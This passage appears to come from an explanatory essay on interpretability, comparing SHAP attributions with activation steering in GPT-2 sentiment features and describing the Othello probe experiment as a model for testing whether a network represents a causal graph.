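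We should expect some of this mismatch, because SHAP explained the probe's output, whereas steering changed the language model's. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review even if the language model doesn't use it to choose the next word. Changing GPT-2's features could not affect the reviewer's actual opinion, which is distinct from both outputs.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP identified the changed features with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance, although the language model's preference moved in the right direction in 77% of cases. The deletion may have changed many features slightly, so failing to find an important feature does not show that the information is absent.

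### Testing for a represented world

An experiment with the board game Othello comes closer to showing that a network uses a representation of the world. Richens and Everitt describe work by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a language model to predict legal moves. A probe could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal values. When the researchers changed those values to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution.

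A board position is a state of the world, not a causal graph, but a similar test could work for the lung system. It would need a network that takes descriptions of interventions as input, and an internal value that appears to encode the direction of the arrow between disease and cough. Reversing that value should change the network's prediction of how cough syrup affects the disease, but could leave its diagnosis of an ordinary patient with a cough unchanged.
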